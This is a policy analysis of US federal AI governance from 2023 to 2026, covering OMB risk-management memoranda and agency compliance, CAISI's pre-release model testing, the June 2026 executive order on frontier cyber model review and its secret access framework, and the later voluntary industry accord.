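Britain funded and built a government AI safety institute without a comparable set of deadlines. In 2023 it committed £100 million to a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Officials did have one important date to prepare for, the international AI safety summit that the prime minister hosted in November 2023, but the funding came first.

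The Associated Press put the American centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. The gap is wider as a share of government spending, since IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain. The British budget is close to the $84 million that IFP recommends for the American centre, but it does not independently support that recommendation, because IFP used the British institute's staffing to check its estimate.

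The British institute also survived a change of governing party, in July 2024, so lasting evaluation capacity can be built without a short deadline. Funding may not fully explain Britain's success, since the institute also had the prime minister's personal backing from the start. Despite its larger budget, the institute has no more authority than its American counterpart. Both rely on companies' cooperation and cannot stop them from releasing a model.

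### The five tests

| Test | Model testing | Developer reporting | DNA screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Own staff and budget, both small | None in the order | NIST's funding uncertain |
| Access | Agreements with five developers, already in use | Legal power to demand information, used briefly | Suppliers must send orders to verified screeners once the rules take effect |
| Repeated use | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | Quarterly reports proposed but never required | No verified screening yet |
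| Consequences | Some fixes, no documented delay to a release | None documented | Loss of grants possible under the new policy |
| Survival | Yes, with new results in 2025 and 2026 | No | Replaced by a stricter policy |

Model testing most clearly meets the criteria of access and repeated use. But developers provide access voluntarily, and one that disliked its results could withhold its next model. The centre could then test that model only after release, in the public version with safeguards in place.

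The best evidence that CAISI's testing has consequences is a small case. In September 2025, eight months after Trump revoked the order, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. But OpenAI chose to make the change, and fixing a flaw quickly is easy compared with delaying a profitable release for months. There is no public record of a company delaying a release because of a CAISI result, and now that the centre has stopped publishing, outsiders might not find out if one did.

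DNA screening could eventually give the government more oversight capacity than model testing has. A laboratory that depends on federal grants can't ignore a rule that puts those grants at risk, and a supplier that fails verification would lose those laboratories as customers. Much of this power comes from research money Congress already spends. The first real evidence will come after October 2027, when NIST's testers try to get a dangerous order past a supplier and the government has to decide what to do if they succeed.

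## Revocation and replacement, January 2025 to spring 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The Brookings analysis *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that the revocation nullified the order but didn't address what agencies had already done under it. M-24-10, the OMB memorandum that required agencies to appoint Chief AI Officers and follow minimum practices, therefore stayed in force for another ten weeks.

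On 23 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14179. It called for a national AI action plan, which the White House published in July, and for new versions of M-24-10 and of OMB's memorandum on buying AI. In April OMB issued the replacements, M-25-21 on agencies' use of AI and M-25-22 on purchasing. The administration mainly objected that the old rules slowed agencies down. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said agencies had fallen behind on AI largely because of "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

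### What OMB kept and what it dropped

Despite that complaint, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) kept most of the duties in M-24-10 and set new deadlines for them.

| Duty | M-24-10 (28 March 2024) | M-25-21 (3 April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Name a Chief AI Officer | Within 60 days | Within 60 days, or keep the current one |
| Convene a governance board (24 major agencies) | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
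| Publish a compliance plan | Within 180 days | Within 180 days |
| Publish an AI strategy (24 major agencies) | Within a year | Within 180 days |
| Publish an inventory | Every year | Every year |
| Apply the minimum practices or stop using the system | By 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | By 3 April 2026, with no extensions |
| Retest risky systems | At least once a year | Periodically |
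| Let people opt out of AI decisions | Required for some uses | Not required |

M-25-21 merged the old "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into one, "high-impact" AI. It kept the test that the AI's output must be a principal basis for a significant decision. Agencies still had to test high-impact systems, assess their impact and get an independent review.

Langevin (2026) compared the two sets of practices in *Who Governs Government AI?* for the Federation of American Scientists. Under the new rules, agencies no longer had to give the public plain-language notice of a risky system or actively look for and reduce discrimination. They had to document effects on civil rights and offer appeals where appropriate. Small, temporary pilots became exempt if the Chief AI Officer approved them. The new memorandum was stricter in one respect, because it required an official to sign a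 statement accepting the risk of each high-impact use after seeing the reviewer's comments.

Langevin also considers the new waivers more permissive. But the grounds for granting one are essentially the same in both memoranda, so any difference would have to come from how officials apply them.

### The autumn 2025 compliance plans

The new compliance plans were due on 30 September 2025. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* found about 20 plans and 14 strategies that autumn. Nine of the 24 major agencies had published neither document, and two had published only a strategy, so at most 13 had published a plan. A year earlier, 19 of the 24 had published one by the deadline and the rest followed within four weeks.

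A 43-day government shutdown began the day after the deadline, and NASA and the Justice Department both mentioned it when FedScoop asked about their missing documents. The shutdown may have prolonged the delays, but it doesn't explain why the plans weren't online on 30 September.

The published plans varied most in how agencies would decide which systems were high-impact. The Department of Transportation had a committee to review AI's effects on safety, rights and security, and a mandatory database that recorded each decision and waiver. The Department of Labor used an assessment form. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small justice agency, was still developing its procedures, according to Langevin. The Securities and Exchange Commission wrote that it "plans to develop a process" for waivers.

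Some agencies had done what they promised in 2024. Homeland Security had written its risk framework. The Department of Energy's earlier plan had said only that a working group would help, but it now had a group that had produced a checklist for identifying high-impact AI. Energy also described its obstacles in almost the same words as the year before, and GSA and Veterans Affairs reused some of their own earlier wording. Either the obstacles hadn't changed or staff had updated an old document without reconsidering it.

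### How many systems were high-impact

After the shutdown, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gave agencies until 22 December to submit their inventories and until 28 January 2026 to publish them. Some agencies missed the publication deadline, including EPA, whose *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) first appeared on 10 February.

OMB's combined list contained 3,611 AI uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) put the increase over the final 2024 list at 69 percent. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reported a 105 percent increase because it compared the new total with the 1,757 uses in the incomplete December 2024 list.

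Even that figure overstates the growth in AI use. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, which a spokesperson attributed to changes in reporting, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the government's total rose by about 50 percent.

Agencies labelled 445 uses as high-impact, up from 351 risky uses in 2024. Veterans Affairs had 215 of them. But the risky share of all uses fell from 16.5 to 12.3 percent, partly because NASA added hundreds of research projects and only one high-impact use. The share also fell because agencies put 110 uses under a new label, for those "presumed high-impact" but determined not to be. Counting those 110 as high-impact and leaving out NASA would bring the share to about 17 percent. This doesn't prove that agencies became more lenient, since M-24-10 also let them remove systems from the risky group.

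Brookings looked for leniency more directly by matching more than 1,000 AI uses across the two years. Agencies kept a high-impact label on 175 of the matched uses they had called risky in 2024, removed it from 32, and added it to eight others. The 32 included nine Justice Department law enforcement systems, some of which helped FBI field offices sort threats by urgency. For more than half of the 32, the agency explained that the AI's output was not the principal basis for a decision.

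That test is hard to apply consistently. Within Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed systems from the high-impact group because their output wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection kept the label on systems whose output it said was not the "sole basis" for action. Both may have been following the rules, since an output can be a principal basis without being the only one. But an official who wants to avoid the minimum practices can easily argue that a human made the real decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to determine whether AI was part of the decision at all.

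### Who met the April 2026 deadline

By 3 April 2026, agencies had to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and checked their inventories.

| Agency | Result |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Answered the compliance questions for 90 deployed uses and moved four others out of deployment |
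| Labor | Reported that its one high-impact use complied and that it had paused or ended any use that did not |
| NASA | Reported compliance, but had not finished the monitoring plan or independent review for its one high-impact use |
| State | Retired one use; two others had no information on appeals |
| EPA | Removed the high-impact label from one use; another did not yet meet every practice |
| Energy | Removed the label from both of its deployed high-impact uses |
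| GSA | Published an inventory without risk levels |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | No updated inventory and no reply |

A shorter version of FedScoop's article lists six agencies as having met the requirements: Labor, NASA, Veterans Affairs, State, GSA and the EPA. On a stricter reading, only Labor and Veterans Affairs met them, because the other four agencies' inventories had gaps. A few other agencies, such as the National Science Foundation, had identified no high-impact AI and so had nothing to bring into compliance.

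Veterans Affairs is only one agency, but it had nearly half of all high-impact uses. Its 90 deployed systems include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. Most of its other high-impact uses were not in full deployment, so OMB's risk questions didn't yet apply to them. The evidence that the 90 comply is thin. Most of OMB's questions are multiple choice, such as whether the agency has tested the system before deployment, so a complete answer doesn't show how well the system performed.

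The agencies that did not reply are a greater concern. Homeland Security officers use Mobile Fortify, an app that photographs people and identifies them from biometric records. The department had been partially shut down for about seven weeks when the deadline passed, but agencies had known about it for a year, and M-24-10 had required similar practices a year before that.

Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses across the government lacked some of the required risk information. Many agencies had published their inventories in January, before the practices were due, so some of the blanks may reflect work in progress. Missing information also doesn't prove that an agency skipped a test, but it prevents outsiders from checking.

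Agencies hardly used waivers. None of the autumn plans disclosed one, and FedScoop described only one, at the Department of Energy. The department had waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it had labelled the tool as not high-impact, so the minimum practices didn't apply. The lack of waivers doesn't necessarily show good compliance, because an agency can instead remove a system's high-impact label. That exempts the system from all the minimum practices, whereas a waiver covers only particular practices for one system and needs renewing every year.

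### More duties, fewer specialists

In September 2025, GAO listed 94 AI requirements that applied across the government or affected all of it. They came from five statutes, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda. GAO counted only requirements with current or future deliverables, so the total excludes the revoked 2023 order. Trump had signed three of the six executive orders in July 2025.

The catalogue doesn't show how fast duties are growing, because GAO had no earlier count to compare it with. The duties vary greatly in size, from maintaining a training programme to supporting a network of research institutes. GAO's unimplemented recommendations are better evidence that agencies were falling behind. In December 2023 GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies about earlier AI requirements. By July 2025 agencies had implemented four, and 16 of the 19 had implemented none.

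Langevin reports that 317,000 workers left the federal government in 2025. The losses included GSA's digital team 18F and Homeland Security's AI Corps, a group of AI specialists. Biden's AI talent surge had brought in experts quickly, but many were still on probation, which can last up to three years, so agencies could dismiss them more easily than other staff.

The number who left is unknown. Brookings could measure only demand for new staff. It found 318 federal job advertisements asking for AI skills in 2024. From the start of 2025 until its report in April 2026, it found 160 for full-time jobs requiring AI expertise. Advertisements are a rough guide to hiring, but the decline is large. The administration has since created the U.S. Tech Force, which recruits technologists for two years. That may ease the shortage, though members will leave at about the time they know an agency's systems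 well.

Turnover among Chief AI Officers is also hard to measure, because the government's AI website no longer lists them. The autumn plans provided some names. OPM had an acting Chief AI Officer after the departure of Greg Hogan, who had run both AI and information technology. At Homeland Security and the housing department, the chief information officer also served as Chief AI Officer. M-25-21 requires agencies to notify OMB within 30 days when the post changes hands or becomes vacant, so OMB should know the turnover rate.

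Purchasing created more work for the remaining staff. M-25-22 required agencies to update their policies on buying AI by 29 December 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommended that agencies systematically collect lessons from their purchases and put them in a shared GSA repository. Otherwise, agencies might repeat one another's mistakes. Sharing lessons can build capacity with fairly few resources, especially at agencies with few experts, but only if someone has time to write the lessons down.

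### The order against state AI laws

Deadlines may have been missed simply because the administration was focused on adopting AI and had little interest in rules that restrain it. Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), helps test this explanation because it aimed to remove restrictions. Trump signed it on 11 December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered onerous.

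The order created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over such laws, and The Next Web (2026) reported that it was operational from 10 January. The Commerce Department had to publish an evaluation of state AI laws by 11 March and refer the onerous ones to the task force. By the same date, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain how consumer protection law applies to AI models and when it overrides state law. Commerce also had to issue a notice that would make states' access to about $21 billion in remaining broadband funds depend on their AI laws, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 federal deadlines that will reshape the AI regulatory landscape*.

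On 24 April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that agencies had not completed or publicly announced three tasks due on 11 March, including the evaluation and the FTC's guidance. The administration had set up the task force on time, but the first list of laws it was to challenge was more than six weeks late. The task force's lawyers could still choose targets themselves, but without the legal groundwork Commerce was supposed to provide.

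The president wanted these tasks done, and the order named the responsible agencies, both led by his appointees. Kennedy's research had found that agencies were more likely to implement an order under those conditions. The delays may reflect the difficulty of the work, since a weak legal argument from the FTC would help the states in court. Three late tasks are a small sample, but OMB had also missed AI deadlines under both Trump and Biden, so lateness is evidently not limited to one president or to safety work.

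### Did the capacity take root?

The continuity between the memoranda may be a sign that AI oversight had become a normal part of government. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the new memorandum had kept many of the old risk practices, which suggested broad support for them. The survival of the inventories and compliance plans is weak evidence for this view, because statutes require both. The minimum practices are better evidence, because OMB had considerable freedom to weaken them. The administration wanted agencies to adopt AI faster, but it still required them to stop using non-compliant systems.

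A less flattering explanation is that the surviving duties were the ones agencies could meet with little effort. OMB made retesting less frequent and dropped public notice and the right to opt out, which require agencies to deal with the people affected. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026) summarised the first year as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice". Effort doesn't explain everything, however. Compliance plans are among the easiest requirements to meet, yet fewer major agencies published them promptly in 2025 than in 2024. Agencies had fewer staff in 2025, and OMB may have pressed them less.

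The evidence supports the view that the mandates built safety capacity at a few agencies and only formal compliance at most of the others. Keeping the same rules after the revocation left Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security with the same duties, but couldn't make them equally able to carry them out. Veterans Affairs reported on the safeguards for 90 systems more than a year after the revocation. It runs hospitals, where staff were probably used to checking medical equipment long before OMB wrote rules for AI. Homeland Security had a detailed framework and plan but published no update when the practices came due.

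### The five tests

Most agencies probably had fewer resources than in 2024. M-25-21 encouraged them to use existing staff and committees wherever possible, while hiring fell and specialist teams closed.

Access to the systems improved somewhat in August 2025, when GSA launched USAi, a shared service that lets agencies try out major AI models. At least one small regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, planned to draw on GSA's resources for its own testing. But trying a general chatbot doesn't test a benefits system built on top of it, and outside companies build many of those systems. Contractors had helped develop 72 percent of the deployed uses for which agencies disclosed an origin. Agencies that can't examine a contractor's model are still allowed to test it from the outside, as they were under M-24-10.

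Agencies produced another round of inventories and plans, but there is little evidence that they repeated their tests. Friedler told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs published less detail on its safeguards in 2025 than in 2024, which makes it harder to tell whether the department tested the same systems again.

The April deadline had some consequences. Veterans Affairs moved four uses out of deployment, State retired one, and Labor reported that it had paused or ended any that fell short. None of them is known to have failed a test, and moving a system back to "pre-deployment" may partly be a change of label. Still, these changes are stronger evidence of oversight than the earlier mandates produced, because they came as a deadline to comply or stop took effect. Politics could also end a system's use. After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the administration ordered agencies to stop using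 the company's software, which appeared in 25 reported uses, according to Government Executive. The order was unrelated to how well the systems performed in agencies' own tests.

Veterans Affairs passes the survival test if its April 2026 answers reflect new tests and reviews, but the published inventory doesn't show whether they do. At the deadline, the public record contained no evidence that Homeland Security and Justice, which use some of the government's most intrusive AI, had done new work on the minimum practices.

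## The June 2026 order: a 60-day deadline for frontier model testing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with alarming hacking abilities. The order gave agencies 30 or 60 days to strengthen the country's cyber defences and arrange to examine the most capable models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the tasks resemble those in President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump had revoked less than 17 months earlier.

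The new order is far shorter and narrower than the 2023 order. It has nine tasks, compared with 150 requirements in 2023, and its tests cover only a model's cyber capabilities, not biological weapons or whether a model escapes human control.

### Nine tasks

Eight of the nine tasks have a deadline. Three tell an official only to "prioritize" something.

| Task | Who | Due | Evidence of delivery |
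|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise the defence of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July | The order names no deliverable |
| Prioritise the defence of the War Department's systems | War Department | 2 July | The order names no deliverable |
| Release cyber directives and guidance | CISA | 2 July | Directive on 10 June, possibly planned before the order |
| Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury, NSA, CISA | 2 July | Launch announced on 14 July |
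| Look for grant money for AI tools that detect flaws | OMB | 2 July | The order requires no public report |
| Expand cybersecurity hiring through the Tech Force | OPM | 1 August | The order requires no public report |
| Develop a classified benchmark and set a threshold | Treasury, NSA, CISA | 1 August | Classified |
| Design a voluntary access framework | Treasury, NSA, CISA | 1 August | An official said it was complete; text unpublished |
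| Prioritise prosecuting people who hack with AI | Attorney general | No date | The order names no deliverable |

(NSA is the National Security Agency, which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive computers. The War Department is the Defense Department's current second name.)

An official told to prioritise cyber defence "by taking appropriate and expeditious action" could comply with a memo, a meeting or a large new programme, so it would be almost impossible to show that the official had missed the deadline. The grants task is nearly as easy to complete. OMB only had to determine whether any existing programme had suitable money available, and it could fully comply by answering "no".

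The order's deadlines were also awkwardly sequenced. CISA had until 2 July to help hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better cyber tools, including "covered frontier models" where appropriate. But the agencies had until 1 August to decide how capable a model must be to count as covered.

### How the review is supposed to work

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA first develop a benchmark, a standard set of tests of a model's advanced cyber capabilities. They use it to set the threshold a model must pass to count as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting CISA and White House officials.

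A developer that joins the framework can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners are meant to include companies that run critical infrastructure, so that these companies can find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers get the model.

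The 30 days are counted back from an event earlier than public release, although news reports often describe them as the 30 days before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give its model to 20 banks on 1 May and to the public on 1 June. The government could have access from 1 April, a month before the banks and two months before the public. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that handed over the model on 28 April would still be within the order's wording, and the testers would have three days before the banks got it.

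Developers don't have to take part. The section on testing states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. The order also contains the usual clauses that bar lawsuits and make the work depend on available funding. According to the Congressional Research Service, the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to join, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short.

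### The cyber directive

CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 eight days after the order. It updates and combines the 2019 and 2021 directives that made agencies fix software flaws within set times (CISA, 2026). Agencies must now rank flaws by four factors, including whether attackers already exploit them and whether the affected system faces the internet. CyberScoop reported that agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria and must check whether anyone has already broken in. They have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to begin meeting the new limits, so it is too early to judge the results.

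The order may not deserve much credit for Directive 26-04. The day after Trump signed the order, CISA's acting director promised a directive to carry it out, according to The Record's *CISA directive for AI executive order to be released this week*. CISA also said that 26-04 reflected the order's priorities. But CyberScoop reported that officials had been discussing the directive for months and that it was unrelated to the order. CISA's notice doesn't mention the order.

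CISA most likely had a directive nearly ready, and the order gave it another reason to publish. A president can get solid work within 30 days this way, but only from an agency that started much earlier.

### Gold Eagle

The White House named the clearinghouse Gold Eagle and announced its launch on 14 July, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The announcement came 12 days after the deadline, but the order only required agencies to "form" a clearinghouse, so they may have met the deadline and announced it later.

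AI tools now report software flaws faster than developers can deal with them, and many of the reports are mistaken or duplicates. The clearinghouse is supposed to check the reports, merge the duplicates and send the urgent ones to people who can fix the flaws. Suppose three tools scan a free program maintained by volunteers and send in 400 reports, of which 100 are mistaken and the other 300 describe 50 real flaws. The volunteers would receive 50 verified reports instead of 400. But an analyst checking ten reports a day would need 40 working days for this one program, unless software did most of the sorting.

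The White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in and ranking flaws, and that it used the government's "existing authorities and resources". The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027. A month after the launch, experts interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive questioned whether Gold Eagle could handle the volume of reports. The reports go to a long-established coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, said the centre lacks the analysts for a programme of this size.

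Several experts also objected to putting the Treasury in charge. Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor pointed out that Congress had given CISA the job of coordinating such work, and he wanted the government to restaff CISA instead. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which helps explain the Treasury's role. But software developers already work with CISA and have had decades to build trust in the Carnegie Mellon centre.

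The experts were more hopeful about the last step, which is to tell companies which patches matter most and what to do if they can't install one. The government knows more than most companies about which industries foreign hackers are targeting. Moussouris advised officials to record a baseline now, because otherwise nobody will be able to tell whether Gold Eagle helped. Recording one would take few resources, and earlier mandates rarely produced that kind of evidence.

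### A finished framework that few people have read

The 60-day deadline fell on Saturday, 1 August. The following Monday a White House official said the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official also confirmed its completion in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* but gave no details of the contents. White House staff briefed companies on Tuesday. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor reported that they and Meta had not seen details of the framework before the briefing.

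The official mentioned only the framework, so the statement doesn't establish that the agencies had also finished the benchmark or set the threshold. The framework can't do much without them, because its first function is to let developers determine whether a model is covered.

The order classifies the benchmarking process but doesn't classify the framework or require anyone to publish it. The White House planned to share the framework only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). An official said the government need not "broadcast" everything that is unclassified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) discussed what remained unknown, and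 there was no sign of a release by early December.

Agencies may have finished on time because much of the work already existed. Semafor reported that people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. By then the testing centre CAISI had been examining unreleased models for nearly two years under its agreements with developers. The deadline may therefore have put an existing practice in writing, and possibly moved control of it towards the NSA, without adding much testing.

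### What outsiders can check

Researchers studying the 2023 order could at least look for the documents. For the 2026 framework, they can confirm that officials met with companies, but they can't see the rules, the threshold or the result of any test.

Some of this secrecy is sensible. If the agencies published their hacking tasks, the answers could end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. This argument applies to test questions and technical findings, but it is a much weaker reason to hide how long a review can last or how a developer can appeal.

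*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) draws this distinction in more detail. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release. Export rules offer a precedent, because for decades the government published its limits on encryption and computer chips while keeping its assessment methods secret. De Mooy argues that a developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to find out what makes a model covered, what happens when the review time runs out, who gets early access and why, how to challenge a decision, and what the public will be told.

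The hardest question is what happens when time runs out. De Mooy wants the developer to be free to release the model then, unless officials invoke a specific legal power to stop it. This would protect companies from an open-ended delay, but an understaffed test team could let a dangerous model through by being slow, whereas a slow drug review keeps the drug off the market.

Defining a covered model also involves a trade-off. The 2023 order used a threshold of computing power, so a company could work out before training whether its model would exceed it. But De Mooy points out that additional training that takes little computing power can give a model new abilities without pushing it over such a threshold. A definition based on measured capability is closer to the danger, but a developer learns whether its model is covered only after building it, and only if the government shares that finding.

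Secrecy also affects competition. Critics told Fortune that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start, as Nolan (2026) reported in August. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected to a "black-boxed" process in which even the criteria and trusted partners would stay secret. De Mooy wrote that about 100 organisations had approved access to advanced models by August, but that the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

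CAISI had also paused its public reports in June. Officials wanted the pause to last while they implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, but it continued into November, three months after they announced that the framework was complete.

Even without publication, members of Congress and inspectors general can examine classified work, and developers know whether government testers ever asked for their models. If a company reported fixing two faults that the government found during 25 days of testing its model, that would be much better evidence of capacity than an official's statement that a framework exists.

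### The June limits on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The government's most forceful actions on frontier models that summer came before the framework was due.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request |
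| About 1 July | The shutdown of Anthropic's models ends after 19 days |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| 1 August | The framework is due |

Most of these dates come from the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and the length of the shutdown comes from De Mooy.

Neither limit was based on the order. For Anthropic's models, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners but in this case removed the models from public access altogether. For GPT-5.6, the government only made a request. OpenAI announced that it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and that it was starting with a limited release at the government's request.

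The Center for American Progress calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the order's clause on licensing. They do contradict the clause's spirit, but legally it only prevents anyone from reading the section on testing as permission to create a licence. It doesn't take away the government's powers under other laws.

It is not publicly known whether test results informed either decision. CAISI had agreements with both companies, so the government may well have had its own results. OpenAI's announcement mentions a preview of capabilities for officials, which could mean a government test or a presentation of the company's own findings. The order's benchmark is very unlikely to have been the basis for either decision, because the agencies would have had to finish it at least five weeks early.

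The reasons for lifting the limits are just as unclear. Officials must have judged that wider access had become acceptable, but they could have based that judgment on a test score, a new safeguard or a negotiation. On the day of OpenAI's limited launch, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said that even the administration did not seem to know what would satisfy it.

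### A light touch or a licence?

On paper, the order is a light-touch measure, and a developer can ignore the framework without breaking any rule in it. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as continuing a federal approach that relies mainly on voluntary tests, industry partnerships and agencies' existing powers.

The progressive Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation both argue that the order works quite differently in practice from how it is written. On its blog, the foundation calls the result a "de facto involuntary licensing" system. The Center for American Progress argues that no single step created a licence, but that officials now effectively decide which standards a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public can have it. After the export controls on Anthropic, a company that received a polite request would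 know what might happen if it refused.

The Center for American Progress is concerned partly that secret rules would make it easy for the administration to punish a company or reward a friend for political reasons. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models. In the Center's hypothetical example, officials approve one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other's. The Center accepts that the government may need to restrict a dangerous model and that its action on Mythos may have been legitimate, but it wants Congress to grant a temporary power to impose such restrictions, with public disclosure and court review.

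The argument that the government was in effect licensing models is convincing for June, when it had one of the most capable models withdrawn and persuaded a rival company to hold another back. In one respect this was harder on the companies than formal licensing, which normally comes with published standards and a right of appeal. But two cases within a month are weak evidence of a permanent system, and both came before the framework.

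The evidence for a political motive is mixed. OpenAI had signed a contract with the Defense Department, yet officials limited it too, two weeks after Anthropic, which suggests that they were worried about security. However, they imposed a compulsory measure on Anthropic and only made a request of OpenAI. That difference may reflect hostility towards Anthropic, or just that Fable was already public and GPT-5.6 was not.

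In the order's opening section, the administration argues that the United States leads in AI because the government has refused to burden the industry with regulation. It says advanced models make the country stronger but also create new national security risks, and it proposes to work closely with companies so that defenders quickly get the best and most secure technology. Officials said in August that they were talking to "many more" companies than the three largest developers.

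One advantage of the voluntary approach is speed. The Commerce Department never finished the reporting rule it proposed under the 2023 order, while the 2026 framework reportedly took two months. The approach also avoids a fight over whether the president has the legal power to demand access. De Mooy notes that the government could not force companies to hand over models without something like the Defense Production Act, which Biden used for the reporting requirement. But a scheme that relies on goodwill works best if companies believe they can refuse, and the events of June gave them reason to doubt that.

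The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different objection, which would apply even if nobody abused the system. It argues that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, which leaves no outsider with the expertise to catch a mistake. The order's text is slightly less clear-cut, because three departments develop the benchmark together and the director must consult others. But the director makes the final determination, and the order provides no independent check.

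The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and take no money from AI developers. But they are less independent of the government, because the Defense Department funds several of them and would choose the assessors. They would probably be good at finding technical errors in the benchmark but less able to resist a politically motivated decision.

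Congress could also build on the voluntary scheme. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider whether to require tests of certain models before release. An arrangement that developers already use could make such a law easier to write. De Mooy fears instead that an informal process run at the White House's discretion will become permanent before Congress acts.

### A new name and new dates

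On 29 September Trump signed another executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that agencies were to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Officials had 60 days to draft a definition.

The June order had allowed the same 60 days for a classified benchmark, a threshold and an access framework. A few people can draft a definition in an office, while a benchmark needs skilled testers, computers and models to try it on, so the length of a presidential deadline is evidently a poor guide to the size of the task. The definition still matters, because agencies' first AI inventories suffered from confusion over what counted as AI.

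On the same day, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (listed as SpaceX in later reports) signed a voluntary accord with the administration. Duball describes its four points, which centre on independent audits and strong internal controls, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

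The accord had no deadlines at first. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in October, a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The task force began work with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

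On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on dates. By the end of the month, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, which should keep models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by that January date.

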